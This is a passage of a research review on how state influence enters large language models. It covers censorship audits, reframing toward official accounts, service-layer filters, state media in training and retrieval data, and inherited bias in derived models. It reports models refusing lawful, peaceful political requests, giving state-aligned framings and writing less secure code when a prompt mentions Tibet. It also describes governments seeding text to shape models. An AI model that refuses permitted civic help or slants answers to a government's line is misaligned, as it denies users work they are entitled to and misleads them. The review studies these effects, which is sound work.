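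In February 2026, *PNAS Nexus* published *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, an audit by Pan and Xu that focused on refusals. They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones. The questions came from three sources: events censored on Chinese social media, events in Human Rights Watch's reports on China from 2015 to 2022, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually before it blocked that whole edition in 2015.

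Almost every question is worded like "Please tell me about the reporter Gao Yu". Others ask about mass detentions in Xinjiang, the Falun Gong movement or the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites. Pan and Xu classed 30 of the questions as less sensitive because the government allows public discussion of the subject or publicises its own account. These include questions about Xi Jinping, the charity law and George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

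Pan and Xu asked each question in 100 separate conversations with each model, or somewhat fewer for Baidu's Ernie Bot. They used software to classify short replies containing phrases such as "sorry" or "I cannot" as refusals, and its classifications matched human ones more than 90 per cent of the time. They called an answer "completely inaccurate" if it left out the essential facts. For example, an answer about Gao Yu had to include the facts that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her.

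The results below are for questions in Chinese. Where Pan and Xu tried several settings for how much a model's answers vary, the table uses the one with the least variation.

| Model | Country | Year | Refused | Average length in characters | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | China | 2023 | 60% | 172 | 8% |
| DeepSeek | China | 2025 | 36% | 265 | 23% |
| Ernie Bot | China | 2023 | 32% | 180 | 18% |
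| ChatGLM | China | 2023 | 10% | 422 | 9% |
| Llama 2, "uncensored" version | US | 2023 | 3% | 319 | Not measured |
| GPT-4 | US | 2023 | 2% | 377 | 10% |
| Llama 2 | US | 2023 | 1% | 315 | Not measured |
| GPT-3.5 | US | 2023 | 0% | 513 | 6% |
| GPT-4o | US | 2025 | 0% | 965 | 8% |

The refusal rates differ sharply between the two countries. In their supplement, Pan and Xu break the Chinese models' refusals down by subject. BaiChuan refused most often on democracy movements, followed by ethnic issues and protests, and seldom refused questions about leaders and official policies. Protecting the people in office may still be an aim, because a model can safely answer a question that only asks who Hu Jintao is by drawing on his official biography.

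The evidence on answer length is weaker than it looks. Refusals are short, so they lower a model's average. Without them, BaiChuan's average rises from 172 to 337 characters. GPT-4o's unusually long answers account for most of the remaining gap between the Chinese and American models. Excluding both refusals and GPT-4o, the Chinese models averaged about 360 characters and the American ones about 390.

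Among the Chinese models, DeepSeek and Ernie Bot gave many more completely inaccurate answers than the American models did, while BaiChuan and ChatGLM did about as well as the American ones. BaiChuan may have avoided errors by refusing the questions it was most likely to get wrong.

Some wrong answers are also more political than others. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. The model may have had little information about him and made this up. Another model, asked about internet censorship, left out the Great Firewall and said the government manages the internet in accordance with the law. That answer is much closer to an official line.

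Seven of the nine models date from 2023, and the only Chinese model from 2025 is DeepSeek, so the table's percentages should not be applied to the models these companies offer now.

### Four explanations for the same gap

An auditor cannot tell from refusal rates alone why two models differ. Suppose Model A comes from the country with the false growth figure and refuses 40 of 100 questions about whether that country's official statistics are accurate. Model B comes from another country and refuses only 5. The gap could come from the language of the questions, the content of A's training text, a developer that avoids controversy everywhere, or the law in A's country. Each comparison below uses invented results to show how to test one of these explanations.

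| Comparison | Result | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the same questions in English | A refuses 32, B still 5 | Language accounts for about 8 points of the gap |
| Ask A about another country's statistics | A refuses 6 | The developer does not avoid such questions everywhere |
| Ask A to pick the independent growth estimates from a list | A gets 95 of 100 right | A's training text did not lack the facts |
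| Test the version of A from before the law | It refused 8 | The law is a likely cause, unless something else changed at the same time |

Even with all four results, some doubt would remain. A could have learned to avoid the subject from thousands of newspaper articles that avoided it, even if its training text also included the independent estimates. A developer that fears losing its licence may also block more than the law requires, and researchers would need the developer's records or an account from someone who worked there to tell whether it did.

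Pan and Xu asked the questions in both English and Chinese. Every model they tested in both languages refused more often in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models, so language cannot explain most of that gap.

Pan and Xu also looked separately at the 30 less sensitive questions, where the gap between the two groups was much smaller. If the Chinese models had refused because they were technically weaker, or because Chinese customers wanted something different, the gap should have been similar on these questions, so the smaller gap is good evidence against both explanations. It is weaker evidence against the explanation that the models lacked training text on the sensitive subjects, because Pan and Xu checked that Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine, had information on the 30 less sensitive ones. A model that learned from the censored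 Chinese internet would therefore know more about those 30. Pan and Xu's software also counted "I do not know" as a refusal, so in some cases the model may have lacked the information.

The third comparison is between earlier and later Chinese models. The tested version of ChatGLM, released before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, refused far less often than the three later models. This fits the legal explanation, but one early model is weak evidence, and Pan and Xu note that ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain the difference.

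Pan and Xu also quote more direct evidence of official pressure, the regulator's own report on a 2025 enforcement campaign. After the campaign, BaiChuan stopped using "questionable data sources" and other companies got better at blocking politically sensitive content. The campaign came too late to explain how the 2023 version of BaiChuan behaved, but it shows that companies change their systems when the regulator demands it. Pan and Xu think regulation is an important factor but say their study does not prove it.

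### The same request in different countries

A later audit kept the request the same and changed the country it was about. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including much newer ones such as GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6. In each request, an ordinary citizen asks for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. One set of requests concerns a new minimum-wage policy in Guangzhou and Wuhan. Matching sets replace those cities with Lyon and Marseille, or with the invented towns of Riverton and Oakvale. Other sets use democracies such as Canada, Germany and Japan.

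The requests also differ in whether the citizen supports or opposes the government and whether they want to organise others or only research and write alone. With 18 policies, this makes 216 political requests for each model. The table shows how often the models refused them in English.

| Models | About China | About a foreign democracy | About an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
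| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models, one from each country | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Changing the place to China raised the Chinese models' refusal rate by 62 percentage points. Kimi, for example, gave a detailed plan for a petition in Canadian cities but refused to help with the same petition in Chinese cities and directed the user to official channels. A general policy of avoiding political activism would not explain this difference.

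The Chinese models also refused citizens' requests for help organising people (59.7 per cent) much more often than requests for help with something they would do alone (32.6 per cent). Even when the citizen wanted to support the government, the models refused 53.7 per cent of requests to organise supporters, against 23.6 per cent of requests for help with a supportive piece of writing. For non-political events such as a charity book drive, organising raised the refusal rate by only 8 percentage points.

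This resembles earlier findings on Chinese social media, where censors removed posts that could bring people together more often than posts that merely criticised the government. Of all the audit results, this one best fits the survival motive, since even a crowd that gathers in support of a government can come to threaten it. But a company worried about its users' safety could produce some of the same pattern, because people who organise politically in China take real risks.

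The models also refused 42 per cent of requests that opposed the government without organising anyone, so they did not simply copy the censors' distinction. To find out whether the models could tell the difference, Liu and colleagues asked the four Chinese models to classify the requests instead of helping with them. Three completed the task and correctly classified 95 per cent of the critical requests that involved no organising, so misunderstanding cannot explain why they refused such requests. The fourth, ByteDance's Doubao, refused even to classify many of the requests about organising in China.

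Language had a different effect here than in Pan and Xu's audit. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, organising still mattered about as much, but the gap in outright refusals between China and foreign democracies fell from 62 points to about 20. This was partly because the models more often avoided the request without openly refusing it, for instance by recommending official channels. Such replies made up 23 per cent of political answers in Chinese and 2 per cent in English. AI reviewers did most of the coding, and the Chinese-language results are preliminary.

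The same audit gives a reason to distrust simple national rankings. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues compared requests to help an authoritarian government, for example by rigging an election, with equally harmful nonpolitical requests. Refusal rates for political requests, relative to nonpolitical ones, were 18 points higher for Chinese models than for American ones, but a difference that large could easily arise by chance with only eight models. It disappeared when they left out GPT-4o and Gemini. A high refusal rate on this test would not be a sign of censorship anyway, because refusing to help rig an election protects voters.

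### American models and foreign rulers

The American models in the same audit refused almost no requests about foreign democracies or invented towns, but they refused 23 per cent of requests about China. Nearly all of the China requests they refused were for help organising people. The published figures imply that they refused about 45 per cent of requests for help organising lawful, peaceful activity in China, and they refused more often when the aim was to oppose the government.

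News reports in August 2026 described a similar pattern for other countries. They covered a study by the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about online content (Osmonbekov, *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, Fortune, 2026). The Board tested ten commercial models on requests for political criticism. Half the countries in the study had restrictive speech laws (China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand, Turkey and Cambodia), and the others, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Taiwan and Chile, were freer.

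On average, the ten models refused 34 per cent of requests about the restrictive countries and 14 per cent of those about the freer ones. The averages include DeepSeek, a Chinese model. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping, and did the same for Saudi Arabia's crown prince and Thailand's king. It produced all five flyers criticising President Trump and all five criticising King Charles. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused every flyer about Xi and the kings of Thailand and Cambodia, but wrote every one about Trump, King Charles and Turkey's president.

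The Board ran its tests from Australia, where Thai and Chinese speech laws do not apply to the user. Yet when Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused requests for flyers about the Thai and Cambodian kings, its written reasoning nearly always mentioned criminal restrictions or laws against insulting the monarch. This suggests that the model had learned to associate the subject with legal danger, but does not show that either government asked Google for anything. The explanations given for Models A and B could also apply here, and company caution looks more likely than foreign law.

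American developers have also made different choices. Gemini 3 Flash and xAI's Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests for political material, whatever the country. With only five attempts per flyer, small differences between leaders mean little, but five refusals for one leader and none for another are unlikely to be due to chance.

A model that will mock an elected president but refuses to mock a crown prince does not obviously help the American government, and may slightly help a foreign one. The Trump flyers are also evidence against the idea that Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick protect the president. But both models came out before the July 2025 order on federal purchases, so they are not evidence of whether that order has changed anything.

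A fair comparison would also test American models on the subjects most awkward for the American government. Pan and Xu asked only about China, so GPT-3.5's refusal rate of zero doesn't show how it would handle questions about secret American surveillance or a disputed military operation. Russian models have had even less scrutiny. None of these audits included YandexGPT or GigaChat, and without such tests nobody can say whether Russia's official values have begun to influence its models' answers.

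### From refusal to reframing

A model that stops refusing sensitive questions can still give the government's version of events. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for this in nine models that can answer questions about pictures. Seven were Chinese, one was American and one came from the French company Mistral. The researchers used 200 images on sensitive subjects, including the man who stood in front of a column of tanks in Beijing in 1989. They also altered some images and asked about some subjects by name without a picture. In total, they collected 21,708 answers in Chinese and English.

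The researchers counted an answer as "state-aligned framing" if it promoted the Chinese government's official account of the subject, for example by calling the tanks a "military parade" or a detention facility in Xinjiang a vocational training centre. Two AI systems, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, judged every answer against a list of facts the researchers had prepared for each image. The figures here come from Claude's judgements.

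The most striking result concerns four successive versions of Alibaba's Qwen.

| Model | Released | Refused | State-aligned framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | August 2024 | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | January 2025 | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | September 2025 | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | November 2025 | 4.6% | 33.0% |

A fluent official account doesn't alert users to look elsewhere, as a refusal does. Audits that search for refusal phrases also miss most of these accounts, and Yang and colleagues found that this method detected only 4.6 per cent of the reframed answers. China's testing rules may encourage developers to replace refusals with official accounts, since they penalise models for refusing too many permitted questions about politics and history as well as for giving forbidden answers.

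But four versions are too few to establish a trend, and they differ in size and design. The newer ones write answers about four times as long, which leaves more room for official phrases. Framing is also hard to judge. When three human experts checked a sample of 200 answers, their agreement on framing was only 0.39, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The AI judges caught fewer than half of the answers that most of the experts considered state-aligned, so the true rates may be higher.

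The comparison between countries is less certain than the one between versions of Qwen. Chinese models framed 12.9 per cent of their answers in the government's favour, against 4.0 per cent for the two foreign models. According to GPT-5.5 and the human experts, the Chinese rate was only about 1.6 times the foreign one, and the difference was not statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the number of tests they ran. The models also differ in age. Both foreign models date from September 2024, and the Qwen model released a month earlier had a similar rate, 4.8 per cent. Later Qwen models had the highest rates, but the audit included no foreign models of the same age.

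The gap was wider for more sensitive subjects, as it was in Pan and Xu. The rate was 18.4 per cent for the Chinese models and 5.9 per cent for the foreign ones on the more sensitive images, compared with 3.5 and 0.4 per cent on the milder images.

The language of the question mattered for every model. Overall, 16.0 per cent of answers in Chinese were state-aligned, compared with 5.9 per cent in English. For the American and French models, the rates were 6.4 per cent in Chinese and 1.6 per cent in English. Training text is a more likely cause of the gap in these models than Chinese law, since much Chinese-language writing about these subjects repeats the official account, and Meta and Mistral did not design the models to pass China's tests. Osmonbekov describes a separate study in which Claude and GPT models answered more favourably about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in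 English.

Liu and colleagues cite *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl and others, 2026) as evidence that models from different political settings take different ideological positions. These differences may arise simply because the staff who choose the training text and reward particular answers share the outlook of the people around them. A model could then favour its own country's view of a conflict without any official having asked for it.

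### Filters outside the model

Many audits, including Pan and Xu's, send questions to a model through a programming interface for developers instead of the website that most people use. The website may add a service-layer filter. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues looked for such filters in five Chinese chat services for their paper *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, written for a network security conference in February 2026. In March 2025, they asked each service 80 sensitive questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and examined the data sent between the service and the user's browser.

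They found that services block at different stages. Some block a question before the model receives it, and some block it after an internet search but before the model starts to answer. All five sometimes remove an answer that the model has started or even finished writing. Qwen's model, for example, answered "Who is the leader of China?" by naming Xi Jinping, but the user saw only a warning about inappropriate content.

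| Service | Questions blocked at least once, out of 240 |
|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 |
| Kimi | 117 |
| DeepSeek | 88 |
| Qwen | 62 |
| Doubao | 14 |

Filters on questions were very consistent. Four of the services blocked a question about what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989 every time someone asked it in Chinese. Filters on answers were erratic because they react to what the model writes, which varies.

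The question about China's leader shows how much an audit's results can depend on how the auditors access a model. In Pan and Xu's audit, questions about leaders were among those that Chinese models refused least. But a model may answer a question about Xi Jinping while the service around it deletes the answer, and an audit of the model alone would not detect the deletion. An audit of the filter alone can likewise miss the model's own refusals. Doubao's filter blocked very little, but that count leaves out anything the model itself had learned to refuse, and the later audit by Liu and colleagues found that Doubao refused even to classify requests about organising in China.

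Ablove and colleagues had also tested the services in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan in February 2025, a few weeks before the main experiment, and found much the same behaviour. A person in Seoul who uses one of these websites therefore also gets answers filtered to suit Chinese rules.

### Motives and government-only systems

An audit records what a model does, but several motives can lead to the same behaviour. The strong reaction of Chinese models to political organising could reflect a government's fear of protest, an engineer's decision to copy a list of forbidden subjects from an older social media product, or a lawyer's wish to avoid trouble. Researchers cannot distinguish between these explanations using refusal rates, but they might be able to with internal messages or testimony. In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, judges could examine emails and memos, yet two courts still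 gave different accounts of why officials had acted.

These audits also covered only publicly available models, so they cannot show whether officials get franker answers from private systems, such as Claude Gov or a Chinese ministry's own model, than citizens get from public ones. To test this, researchers would have to ask both versions the same questions, and only the government or its supplier could give them access to the private one.

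## What experiments show about how state influence enters models and spreads

Audits compare finished models, which differ in many ways at once. In an experiment, researchers change one thing, such as the text a model learns from, and measure how its answers change. The strongest experiments on state influence concern government control of the media. A government that controls a country's newspapers and websites also shapes what a foreign company's model will learn about that country, and it needs no law, contract or contact with the developer to do so.

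### State media in the training text

*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) reports six linked studies. Five concern China, and the sixth compares 37 other countries.

The researchers first searched CulturaX, an open collection of web pages in many languages that developers can use for training. They looked for pages that shared five-word sequences with either of two sets of official text, news articles that the Communist Party's Publicity Department scripts for the press and articles from the Party's study app, Xuexi Qiangguo. They found 3.1 million matching documents, or 1.64 per cent of the Chinese-language ones, which made such text about 41 times as common as Chinese Wikipedia entries. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share rose as high as 24 per cent. The overall figure therefore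 greatly understates how much of the training text about Chinese politics is official.

Commercial developers don't publish their training text, so Waight and colleagues tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic indirectly. They took 1,000 phrases typical of state media and 1,000 from ordinary Chinese web pages, gave each model the first half of each phrase, and asked it to continue. The models completed between 3 and 10 per cent of the state phrases, at least as often as the ordinary ones. The state phrases were therefore probably in the training text, but the test does not show that they changed the opinions the models express. A model could have learned an official slogan from an article criticising that slogan.

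Newer models complete more of the phrases, according to *Memorization Evidence*, a companion page that adds models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers told the newer models to continue the text without comment and let them write four times as much, and a match anywhere in the reply counts.

### Training a model on state media

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers further pretrained separate copies of Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta, each on scripted news, other state-controlled news or general Chinese web pages. Osmonbekov reports that they chose this model because its original training text contained almost no Chinese state media. They asked each copy about China's leaders, institutions and politics, and compared its answers with those of a Llama 2 model that had no further pretraining.

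After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the retrained copy gave the more favourable answer nearly 80 per cent of the time when the questions were in Chinese, compared with the roughly 50 per cent expected if the extra text had no effect. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the copy trained on 64,000 articles described the country as democratic, while the baseline answered that it was an autocracy.

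All three kinds of text made the model more favourable to the government, with scripted news having the largest effect and general web pages the smallest. Part of the change behind the 80 per cent figure therefore came from learning more Chinese text of any kind, so the difference between the copies is a better measure of what state control adds. Even that comparison is imperfect, because general Chinese web pages include some official text and much writing by people who avoid criticising the government. The 80 per cent figure also counts how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much, so an answer with one extra compliment counts the same as one denying that the government ever arrested anyone.

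The concentration of state media was also artificial. Every document in the scripted set came from the state, whereas in CulturaX about 6,400 of every 390,000 Chinese documents matched official text. The experiment shows that state media can change a model's answers, but it doesn't measure how much state media has changed the answers of any commercial model.

*How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, another companion page, reports that training on this Chinese text also changed answers in other languages, most of all in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many of its characters. A user writing in Japanese could therefore get a more favourable answer about the Chinese government because of articles meant for readers in China.

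### The same question in two languages

Outsiders can't retrain ChatGPT or Claude on different newspapers, but they can test whether the models describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English, as would be expected if they learned from Chinese state media. Osmonbekov reports that the Chinese answer was more favourable in 68.8 per cent of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6 per cent for GPT-3.5, 84 per cent for GPT-4o and 88.2 per cent for Claude Opus.

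AI systems judged these answers, but people reached a similar result. Nine raters, who did not know which language each answer came from, judged GPT-3.5's Chinese answer more favourable 75.3 per cent of the time. On questions that had nothing to do with China, their choices were close to chance, which is evidence against the model simply being more polite in Chinese. The pattern also appeared with questions that real users had asked.

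For the sixth study, the researchers chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of their main language. They put 6,051 prompts to four models in English and in those languages. The less free a country's press was, the more the answers in its own language tended to favour its government. Where the press was freest, language made little difference, and answers in the local language were sometimes slightly less favourable than those in English.

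This is a correlation, as Waight and colleagues acknowledge. Countries with less press freedom may have less online text in their languages, and some of their citizens may sincerely approve of the government. The choice of judges was also a weakness. GPT-4o judged the GPT models and Claude Opus judged the Claude models, and a judge may share the bias of the model it assesses. *Cross-National Audit*, a companion page with newer models, finds the same relationship using a panel of six judges for most models. But it excludes any question that a model refused, which removes a third of the questions for DeepSeek V4 Pro and very few for GPT-5.5.

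Research on ordinary party politics supports the link with training text. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) compared the positions in the training text of three open model families with the models' own positions on eight issues, such as welfare and migration. The correlation was 0.88, out of a maximum of 1. It was already present in most models before post-training and persisted afterwards, though the data needed to follow it that far had been published for only one family. This evidence is also correlational, but it suggests that post-training does not automatically remove what a model learned earlier.

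### State media from 136 countries

China has an unusually large state media system, so it might be an exception. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) released 118 million state media articles in 114 languages, all found in existing training data. They used a public database to sort the outlets into independent ones, such as the BBC, and ones under editorial control, such as Russia's RT.

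State media makes up only 0.2 to 0.6 per cent of the English web pages in each batch of training data. Within that share, the proportion from controlled outlets rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in 2025. The number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled around 2016, and the number from independent outlets fell sharply in 2024. Li and colleagues think the 2024 fall probably happened because publishers blocked the programs that collect web pages for AI companies. An independent broadcaster that blocks these programs may unintentionally leave models with a larger proportion of government news.

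The 93 per cent figure depends partly on how the database labels outlets. In 2025 the database moved the American government's own broadcasters, including Voice of America, from independent to controlled, and Li and colleagues applied the 2025 labels to every year. With the 2022 labels, the rise is still large, from 33 to 82 per cent. Reporting from a "controlled" outlet is also not necessarily false, as the category includes Al Jazeera, for example.

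State outlets supply a larger share of the text in smaller languages. They account for 17.8 per cent of the Uyghur pages in the data and 7.8 per cent of the Belarusian ones, and more than half of these pages come from state-controlled outlets. The share for Norwegian Nynorsk is almost as high as for Belarusian, but all of it comes from an independent broadcaster. The size of the state's share therefore doesn't show whose interests the text serves.

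For Chinese, Li and colleagues found only 0.2 per cent, compared with 1.64 per cent in CulturaX. The two teams used different data, and Li and colleagues counted pages on state outlets' websites, while Waight's team looked for official wording wherever it appeared. Brandon Stewart, one of Waight's co-authors, explains in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) that official phrases move through newspapers, apps and reposts until they look like part of ordinary public discussion. A developer that removed every state website from its training data would still keep many of these copies.

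### When a chatbot looks up its answer

State influence can enter through retrieval as well as training text. Many chatbots search for documents when a user asks a question and base the answer on what they find. State media has an advantage here because it is usually free to read. A report from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish American think tank, argues that chatbots often send users to state outlets because much of the Western press is behind paywalls (FDD, 2026).

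Li and colleagues tested how retrieval affects models' answers about 251 disputed territories, such as Crimea. They used 720 questions in several languages to ask four models which country each territory belongs to. Before answering, the models received articles from state media. In one version, the articles came only from outlets of the country whose language the question was in, so a question in Russian came with Russian articles. In another, the articles came from all the countries that claimed the territory. The researchers also compared state media in English, which mostly addresses foreigners, with state media in each country's own languages.

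The articles moved answers towards the claims of the country that published them, and articles in English moved them most. Li and colleagues measured how often answers agreed with Wikipedia in the language of the country that controls a territory and in the languages of its rivals. When each question came with one country's English articles, one of these rates was more than twice the other for Llama 3.1 and Command-R. English articles may have had the largest effect because they are more one-sided or because models absorb bias more easily in English, but the experiment could not separate the two explanations.

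Retrieving from state media also made answers less accurate in 8 of 16 comparisons and more accurate in only 2, while retrieving from Wikipedia improved them in 7 of 8. Accuracy here means agreement with Wikipedia, which favors retrieval from Wikipedia and is a debatable standard for territories that governments still dispute. Mixing state media articles from the rival countries made answers more consistent across languages but produced the lowest accuracy.

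The four models are old by current standards, and two of them are fairly small. A real search engine would return private newspapers, academic work and Wikipedia alongside state media, so the effect on an ordinary user is probably weaker. The test is closer to real life where one government supplies most of the online content in a language.

### Influence without an order

Suppose every newspaper in a country reports the finance ministry's false figure of 3 per cent growth, and a foreign company trains a model on those articles. The model may then give the false figure to people who ask in the country's language and a lower, independent estimate to people who ask in English. This can happen even if the ministry has never contacted the company and the company has never tried to please it.

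Waight's team calls this "institutional influence". Unlike in deliberate alignment, nobody chose to make the model favour the ministry, yet a citizen who asks about growth gets the same answer as they would from a model aligned to serve the regime. Stewart says that language models "separate the message from the messenger". Readers of a state newspaper know who publishes it, which warns them about its claims, but a chatbot presents the same claims in its own words, often with no source.

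In an intermediate case, a government deliberately writes text for models without the developer's knowledge. *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes an editor at NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, as saying that state-backed outlets increasingly imitate real media, often mainly to plant false claims in AI models. Waight and colleagues suspect that the bias they measured was an unintended result of how developers train models, but they warn that governments could deliberately exploit it in future. Governments already pay for propaganda aimed at their citizens, and any effect on foreign models adds no expense, so their incentive to publish more of it grows as more people rely on chatbots.

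This route gives a government much less control than an order would. The government can't choose which pages a developer keeps or make a model refuse a question. Critics abroad can publish too, and their articles enter the same training data. A government has the best chance of success when it has a monopoly on publishing in its language, because it doesn't have to compete with many independent writers in other countries.

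### Japanese models with Chinese origins

State influence can also spread through the models that companies build on. Companies often retrain an open-weight model from another country for their own market because this costs much less than building a new one. Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, counted 19 models that six Japanese companies had made from Chinese ones by the end of July 2025, most of them from Alibaba's Qwen. Some are officially registered as "domestic base models" in projects run by Japan's economy ministry and a national research agency.

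Ito and Takaguchi tested four Japanese models based on Qwen, 17 Chinese models and four versions of Meta's Llama. They asked each 300 questions in Chinese about subverting the state, harming its security or image, and separatism. The questions came from a practice set that a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University wrote to help developers meet the official safety requirements. As in Pan and Xu's audit, software detected refusals by their wording, and also counted reservations such as "As an AI language model".

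| Models | Refused or expressed a reservation |
|---|---|
| 17 Chinese models | 40.7% |
| Japanese model A | 0% |
| Japanese model B | 0% |
| Japanese model C | 11% |
| Japanese model D | 35.7% |
| Four versions of Llama | 5.8% |

The rates alone don't prove that models C and D inherited Chinese censorship. One version of Llama reached 21.3 per cent, well above model C's rate. Many of the questions are requests for help spreading false information or inciting unrest, which ordinary safety training may also teach a model to refuse.

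The two models' answers are better evidence. When asked about Taiwan, Model C called it an inseparable part of China and cited the Chinese constitution. Model D called the Uyghur independence movement illegal, violent and destructive. A Japanese company had little reason to teach its model either position, so Qwen is the most likely source.

Ito and Takaguchi compared existing models instead of running a controlled experiment with models they retrained themselves. They withheld the names of the four models, so readers can't compare each one with the version of Qwen it came from. They also asked the questions in Chinese, while most customers of these models would write in Japanese.

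The results give some reason to think that retraining can reduce the influence. Models A and B never triggered the software, and when Ito and Takaguchi read the answers themselves, they found that much of the political character had gone. But all four Japanese models had received further training on Japanese text, so this training alone can't explain why the influence disappeared from only two of them. A model that never refuses can also still give the official account. The Llama 2 experiment showed how quickly new text can move a model towards a government's view, but it did not test whether different text would move it back.

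Buyers who can't inspect a model's origins may therefore acquire another state's positions along with its technology. The same could happen with Russian models if Russia's plans to export them succeed. A country that wants sovereign AI could own the computers and employ the engineers but still have a model that repeats a foreign government's account of a border dispute.

### From questions about China to questions about other countries

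Influence can also spread across subjects. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Slovak think tank CEIAS, examined how Chinese models answer questions that aren't about China. In April 2026, the study put the same 40 questions about 36 countries and Taiwan to four Chinese models. The questions ranged from food and geography to protests, minorities and foreign policy.

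For example, when Kimi K2.5 was asked how Australia sees the international order, its answer gave Australia one sentence and then praised China's commitment to peace under the leadership of the Communist Party. About one in ten English answers replaced much or all of the information about the other country with material about China. Questions about food or geography rarely had this effect, except when they were about Taiwan. Qwen's answer to a question about Taiwan's national cuisine began by asserting that Taiwan belongs to China.

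The table gives the share of such answers on the ten topics where they were most common.

| Model | Questions in English | Questions in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | About 14% | About 14% |
| Average | 24% | 59% |

CEIAS found that the topic of a question affected the answer more than the country did. A question about political opposition could produce Chinese slogans whether it concerned one of Beijing's partners or one of its rivals. This looks like overgeneralization from training. A model trained to give an approved answer whenever human rights come up may do so even when the question is about Estonia. Qwen's lower rate shows that developers can avoid much of this. A China Media Project investigation cited by CEIAS found that an earlier Qwen model had internal instructions to answer positively about China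 and neutrally about the United States, Kenya and Belgium.

CEIAS attributes the spillover to China's regulations, but its study cannot establish the cause because it compared topics, countries and languages without changing any model's training. It also included no models from outside China, so it cannot show how often an American model would bring up its own country. Claude scored the answers, and each model answered each question only once in each language. The questions went through OpenRouter, a service that passes them to companies hosting the models. Some of those companies may have added their own instructions, so a model running on a buyer's own computer might answer differently.

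### From answers to actions

These studies measured how models answer political questions. There is much less evidence about AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers and code editors and could make decisions based on a bias. The closest evidence comes from the security company CrowdStrike, whose findings CEIAS summarises. DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code about 19 per cent of the time. When the request included a politically sensitive detail, such as saying the code would be used in Tibet, the likelihood of severe security flaws rose by up to 50 per cent, even though the programming task itself was not political.

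China's published standard does not call for faulty code, so this may be an unintended effect of political training. The result comes from one model and shows only that a political detail can change the quality of unrelated work.

An agent that gathers its own information would also be exposed to whatever governments publish. If a foreign lender's agent searched the local press for last year's growth, it would find 3 per cent everywhere and might recommend the loan without saying where the figure came from. Neither Waight's team nor Li's tested whether an agent would act on such a figure or first look for tax receipts and electricity data.

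## What surveys show about national values

A developer that wanted to align a model with a nation's people, and not just its government, would first have to find out what those people value. Official lists of values show only what a government wants them to value, so researchers have surveyed residents, collected opinions from the news, and asked members of the public to judge a model's answers. People in the same country disagree a great deal, which is a problem for all these methods.

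### Disagreement within countries

The World Values Survey has asked people around the world many of the same questions since 1981. In *A New Way to Look at the Data*, Hanel, Maio and Manstead (2018) used its sixth round, which covered 86,272 people in 60 countries, to measure how much groups have in common. Their measure is like plotting each group's answers as a curve and calculating the area the two curves share. They compared people by country, sex, age, education, income and religion on 22 subjects, such as moral attitudes and trust. On average, two groups' answers overlapped by more than 90 per cent.

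Two countries' average survey answers can differ clearly even when their people's answers overlap a great deal. Yemenis trust science more than Americans do, by about half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers spread), but the two countries' answers overlap by 80 per cent. The largest gap was between India and Libya, whose answers overlap by only 42 per cent. But the median answer was 6.3 out of 10 in India and 9.7 in Libya, so most people in both countries trusted science.

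Comparing countries one question at a time can make them look more alike than they are, because many small differences can add up to a distinct outlook. Countries also differ more on some subjects than others. In the survey's seventh round, a person's country accounted for about 31 per cent of the variation in answers about sexuality and 26 per cent for religion, but only 9 per cent for science and technology. Country never accounted for more than half of the variation, so answers varied more within countries than between them.

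National averages also change. *Worldwide divergence of values* compared survey answers from 76 countries between 1981 and 2022 and found that countries had moved apart, especially on tolerance and self-expression, where rich Western countries increasingly differ from the rest. A model could therefore reflect a national pattern, at least for a while, but not values that the whole nation shares.

### A Korean test based on residents' answers

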